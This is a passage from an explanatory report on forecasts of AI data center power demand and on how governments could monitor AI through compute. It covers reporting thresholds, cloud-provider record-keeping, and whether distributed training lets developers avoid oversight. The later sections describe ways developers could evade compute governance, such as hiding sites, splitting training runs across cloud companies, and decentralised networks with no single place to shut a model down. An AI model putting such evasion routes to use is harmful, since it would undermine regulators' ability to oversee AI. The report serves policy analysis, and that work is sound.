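The first row uses the same 70% annual growth rate as RAND but reaches less than half of RAND's total. EPRI applied the rate to all AI data centers, whereas RAND's figures fit 70% growth in the amount added each year. In 2025 the additions were almost as large as the existing total, so RAND's total nearly doubles that year and approaches 70% growth only later. The two forecasts also seem to end at different times. EPRI's 140 GW is five years of growth from 10 GW, which ends around the start of 2030, while RAND's forecast runs to the end of that year. At the start of 2030, RAND's total would be roughly 200 GW.

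RAND's method better suits a forecast based on chip production, because production determines how much capacity is added each year. EPRI's own investment rows work this way, but the 100 GW in the third row looks too low. A footnote describes additions of 14 GW in 2025, growing 40% a year through 2029, which would bring the total to more than 160 GW.

### The totals by late 2026

AI's power needs were already above RAND's projection at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 GW, compared with RAND's 21 GW. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. With the smaller multipliers that Pilz and colleagues used for 2025, the same chips would need about 27 GW.

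The 30 GW figure is probably higher than the capacity in operation at the time, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered chips, which buyers may take months to install. Epoch AI also had to extrapolate some sales for the last quarter of 2025. RAND's starting point may also have been too low, in which case part of the gap existed before 2025.

No equally precise total has been published for late 2026. Ostrovsky gives only "tens of gigawatts" for the middle of the year. But the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks had 20.4 GW of facility power in late November and an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. If the remaining compute needs as much power per chip, the total is about 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW given the uncertainty in the 46%. The total may be toward the upper end, because the tracked sites are mostly new and their chips are probably more efficient than average. By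 the same arithmetic as before, RAND's path reaches about 38 GW at the end of 2026.

RAND's assumption of 70% annual growth has also held up. Epoch AI found that newly sold computing capacity grows 2.5× a year. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows by about 80% annually, slightly faster than RAND assumed. But almost nine tenths of the 327 GW would be added after 2026, so growth so far is little evidence of whether chip makers and utilities can keep up that pace. Reaching 327 GW from Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW at the end of 2025 would require growth of about 61% a year.

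EPRI's forecast already looks too low, especially for the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the country has 72% of the world's AI compute, which would mean more than 20 GW of the 30 GW at the end of 2025. EPRI had assumed 5 GW for that year and an American share of only half. Worldwide capacity would now have to grow by just 35% a year to reach the 100 GW that EPRI forecast for the start of 2030.

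Forecasters have raised their figures accordingly. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, put American AI data centers at up to 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, twice the forecast Epoch AI had helped prepare a year earlier. EPRI raised its 2030 forecast for all American data centers by 55 to 65% over its 2024 estimates, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Forecasts differ partly because they use different methods. Rhodium Group warns that counting requests for grid connections leads to overestimates, a problem that forecasts based on chip shipments avoid.

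### How much power the American grid could add

RAND returned to the supply side in 2026. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) began with 66 obstacles to adding power capacity and narrowed them down to 17 that the federal government could help to remove by 2030. The researchers estimated how much capacity each group of reforms could unlock:

| Obstacle | Capacity by 2030 |
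|---|---|
| Slow and costly grid connections | 65–130 GW |
| Rules that discourage backup and on-site generation | 11–106 GW |
| Permitting delays | 16–54 GW |
| Poor use of existing transmission lines | 0–7 GW or more |
| Total | 92–297 GW |

Even the lower total is close to the 100 GW that Ostrovsky gives for American AI data centers. But factories, electric vehicles and other users would compete for the same capacity, and RAND's figures depend on reforms that haven't happened yet. Much of the higher total consists of backup and on-site generation for emergencies or periods of stress on the grid. If 72% of RAND's 327 GW were in the United States, AI alone would need about 235 GW there. The reforms could supply that much only if most of them did nearly as well as RAND hopes.

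Two other RAND studies examine specific bottlenecks. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 U.S. sites, including 17 Department of Energy sites and three retired power plants, and found that most had only moderate potential. Two sites in Texas and one in Missouri ranked highest. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines the supply of electrical equipment, which could delay projects that already have permits and fuel.

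Ostrovsky is more optimistic. Electricity is cheap compared with AI hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably also pay for power, if necessary from their own gas turbines. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way. He also cites an estimate that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, but adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. The growth of the largest sites since 2024 supports his view so far, but those sites need one or two gigawatts each. The disagreement matters more for the tens of gigawatts a year that RAND's path requires from 2027.

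### The 40% ceiling on growth

In 2023 Pilz and Heim thought that data center capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year. AI capacity has grown far faster, from about 11 GW at the start of 2025 to between 21 and 30 GW by the end of the year. But their forecast was for the whole industry, of which AI was still a small part.

The industry as a whole has grown by well under 40% a year. S&P Global estimates that the IT power demand of American data centers grew 8% in 2022 and 19% in 2024. Worldwide, data centers' electricity use rose 17%, from 415 TWh in 2024 to the IEA's figure of 485 TWh in 2025. Electricity use can understate growth in capacity while operators are still filling new buildings.

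The ceiling will be harder to stay under as AI becomes a larger part of the industry. At 70% utilization, the 415 TWh used in 2024 implies a total capacity of about 68 GW, including about 11 GW for AI. If the rest of the industry stopped growing and AI followed RAND's path to 327 GW, total capacity would have to grow by about 15% in 2025, 30% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and nearly 50% in each of the next two years. That path would stay under the ceiling until about 2028. If total growth were capped at 40% from then on, AI would reach roughly 290 GW in 2030.

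## How could governments use these findings to monitor and regulate AI?

An AI supercomputer that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, and only a few manufacturers make its chips. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim suggested that governments could use such facts to oversee AI, and they left the details to a follow-up essay, *An assessment of data center infrastructure's role in AI governance*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case at length, arguing mainly that governments can measure and control compute more easily than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. Its 19 authors, including Pilz, come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They differ widely on which policies would be desirable, and the paper prescribes none.

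### Why compute can be governed

The argument depends on the premise that compute strongly affects what AI systems can do. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that performance improves fairly predictably as developers add more compute. They give four properties that make AI hardware governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. The measurements in the earlier sections support all four to different degrees.

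AI supercomputers have become easier to detect since 2024 because the largest draw far more power. The paper described systems that drew "up to dozens of megawatts", while the largest now draw more than a gigawatt. But the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way.

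Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Five American companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government would need the cooperation of only a few companies to deny someone large-scale access. Smuggling makes this kind of exclusion harder, because a government can't cut off chips it has lost track of.

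Chips are also easy to quantify for anyone with access to the machine because their specifications are published. Outside estimates are rougher. In the 2025 dataset, the American lead over China was 4.8-fold or 7.7-fold depending on the unit, so any reporting rule would have to specify the number format.

The supply chain is the best-supported of the four checkpoints. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the success of Epoch AI's customs-based estimates suggests that governments could count chips reliably close to where they are made. Chips manufactured in China bypass this checkpoint, so governments will learn less from it about Chinese compute as that production grows.

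### Company reports, foreign capacity and cloud customers

Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. Total capacity becomes the more useful figure if developers spread training over several sites, because the largest single machine then no longer limits the size of a training run. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of AI chips and mandatory reports on the compute used in training.

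Pilz and colleagues also propose that governments collect intelligence on other countries' compute, partly because it could help verify future agreements on AI. If a treaty required its members to declare their AI data centers, other members could compare the declarations with satellite images and chip shipments, and would probably notice an undeclared gigawatt campus. A false figure for a declared campus would be much harder to detect. Estimates from satellite images can be off by a factor of 1.4, so they might not reveal that a site declared at 1,000 MW has 1,400 MW. That 400 MW difference is more than Colossus needed in March 2025. Detecting it would require inspections or chip counts.

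Satellite images don't show which developer is renting a machine. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, therefore propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would have four tasks:

- protect models and data from theft
- keep records of how much compute each customer uses
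- verify who the customers are and what kind of work they run
- restrict access for customers who break the rules

Cloud companies already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think these records would probably be enough to tell large-scale training from other work and to estimate how much compute it uses, without access to the customer's code or data. These records would not show what data a developer trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such details without disclosing the underlying data.

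The proposal also covers companies that supply their own compute, which is necessary because Google and Meta train models on their own hardware. In these cases the developer keeps its own records, so a regulator would need some independent check. Heim and colleagues add that the scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Sastry and colleagues warn of other risks, including loss of privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and a concentration of power in whoever controls access to compute. They recommend excluding small-scale AI and all non-AI computing from any such regime.

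### Reporting duties in late 2026

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a short-lived requirement for companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster in a single data center that could exceed 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Developers also had to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order told the government to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Colossus, at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, was over the cluster threshold. The Meta machine that led the 2025 dataset nine months before Colossus had only a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it.

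President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed detailed rules. The duty to report clusters ended with the order. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it covers developers' safety plans and serious incidents rather than the hardware they own.

The European Union also regulates AI models rather than the hardware used to train them. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026.

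The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 separately requires European data center operators to report performance indicators such as water consumption. Tech Policy Press' *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (2026) discusses an investigation by the journalism network Investigate Europe, which found that many operators do not report at all. A confidentiality clause, added after industry lobbying, also lets companies withhold the energy and water use of individual sites from the public. Companies would probably also resist a duty to report compute, since they regard the size of their clusters as a commercial secret.

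### From a machine's size to a training run

The legal thresholds are based on the number of operations in a training run, which regulators can estimate from Pilz and Heim's measurements of machines. They multiply a machine's speed by its utilization (the share of theoretical speed it achieves in practice) and by the length of the run. A machine with 200,000 H100s and a speed of 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, running at 40% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would perform about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would pass the EU threshold in under two days.

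The same arithmetic gives the smallest machine that could reach each threshold in 100 days. The power figures use the multipliers that Pilz and colleagues applied to Colossus.

| Training run | Time on 200,000 H100s | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU) | 1.4 days | 2,900 | 5 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (2023 US order, California) | 14 days | 29,000 | 45 MW |
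| 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 100 days | 200,000 | 300 MW |

A developer could reach the EU threshold in a data center half the size of those that *Compute at Scale* counted as large, or an even smaller one with newer chips. A list of large data centers will therefore miss some developers the AI Act covers, but it is much more useful for finding those who can go far beyond the threshold.

The calculation also starts from a known number and type of chips. An observer who knows only that a site draws 300 MW can estimate its computing much less precisely, because the same site could do two to three times as much with chips three years newer than the H100. Utilization is also uncertain. At 30% instead of 40%, the run would come to about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

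Power use doesn't show what the computing is for, either. A site that serves users all day could draw as much power as one that trains a new model. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates by NVIDIA and Amazon that serving users made up 80 to 90% of AI computing. The figure of 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is therefore what the machine could do if its owner used all of it for one training run lasting 100 days. To find out whether that happened, a regulator would need the owner's usage records, the kind Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to keep.

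### Building more power at home

Pilz and Heim's work on electricity focuses instead on securing enough power for American AI projects. RAND's 2025 forecast warns that permitting problems and power shortages delay these projects and could drive companies abroad. According to TweakTown's summary, moving abroad could weaken American competitive advantages and increase security risks. About two months later, Pilz and Heim joined Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues in advising the White House on how to expand energy capacity for AI (*Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, 2025).

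In its 2026 study of the power grid, RAND recommends that the federal government plan energy projects on federal land and review similar projects together rather than one by one. It also recommends that grid operators let new power plants use spare connection capacity at existing sites, which avoids the full connection process. RAND stresses that the reforms depend on one another, since a faster permit is of little use to a power plant that then waits years for a grid connection.

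Some evidence supports the worry about relocation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported that AI companies were increasingly looking abroad for energy. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, published in June 2026, concludes from an economic model that the time it takes to get power affects a data center's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Yet companies have not left on any visible scale, and Epoch AI estimates that the American share of new AI compute has recently risen. Many companies have avoided the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power.

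More electricity supply in the United States would help the American government oversee AI in two ways. The government has legal authority over data centers in the country that it would lack over the same machines abroad. Ample power at single sites also removes one of the main reasons to spread a training run over many smaller sites, which are harder to track.

A government could also attach conditions to its help. The Institute for Progress proposes "Special Compute Zones", where AI companies would get faster permits and help with financing in return for committing to protect their technology from foreign adversaries. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, suggests that anyone who requests a very large grid connection could be required to disclose the site's major customers, whether it will support frontier training, and whether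 it has emergency shutdown procedures. Regulators would then have much of the information they can't get from power data alone.

The two aims conflict over speed. If companies choose sites mainly by how soon they can get power, every added condition makes a country less attractive, and the conditions most useful for oversight may take the longest to check. A disclosure rule tied to the grid would also miss sites that run on their own gas turbines, as xAI's early Memphis site did. A deeper conflict is over the overall pace of AI. Sastry and colleagues list slowing it among the possible uses of compute policy, while RAND's advice is meant to let AI capacity grow faster. A government could require reporting while expanding the power supply, but it could hardly combine RAND's program with a policy of slowing AI.

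### The objection from distributed training

Compute governance relies on large training runs needing large, conspicuous sites. Distributed training, in which developers train one model across several sites, could undermine that premise. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that developers usually run many copies of a model, which each process part of the data and constantly combine what they have learned, so the chips need extremely fast links. Newer algorithms let each copy work alone for much longer, which can cut communication by up to a factor of 500. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had already trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet.

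If this works for the largest models, no single site needs to be big enough to attract attention. A run could also use several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it, so thresholds applied to each company separately would fail. Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about networks of volunteers with no central coordinator, because there would be no company to regulate and no single place to shut the model down. When they wrote, no existing network was fully free of central control, though some developers were aiming for that.

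In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), Heim and Pilz argued that distributed training spreads chips over more places but not over more owners. Only around a dozen companies have enough compute to train a leading model, even counting all their sites together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. If cloud companies shared this information, a customer couldn't escape notice by splitting a training run among them. The individual sites would still be too large to keep secret, and connecting them would require major, easily observed fiber construction.

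The point about ownership is the strongest part of the reply, and it applies best to the largest models. A run of 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs the same 200,000 H100s whether they are in one place or ten. Kryś and colleagues agree that the biggest technology companies will probably stay in the lead and that controls on chip exports remain relevant. The reply offers little reassurance about models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because such a run needs only 2,900 H100s. These cost roughly $120 million at 2023 prices, and far more than a dozen companies can afford that.

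The argument about fiber is also weaker than it sounds. Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States already has vast amounts of unused fiber, and algorithms that communicate less need fewer new cables. But developers have kept building larger single sites since 2025, even though these are difficult to power. This suggests that spreading a training run across sites still makes it considerably less efficient, as Transformer inferred from the companies' building plans at the time.

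Reinforcement learning could change this. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, and the chips need to exchange updates less often than when it first learns from large amounts of text. Transformer notes that a shift toward reinforcement learning could remove the need for both large sites and heavy fiber links. An early model trained this way on scattered hardware, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, appeared to perform worse than the model it started from, but Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the distributed method was the cause. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the field understood this kind of training less well.

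Chip purchases would remain visible even if training were distributed across several machines, which strengthens the case for having companies report their total compute as well as their largest machine. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), by Rahman, who coauthored the 2025 supercomputer dataset, assesses how feasible it would be to avoid oversight this way and recommends countermeasures.
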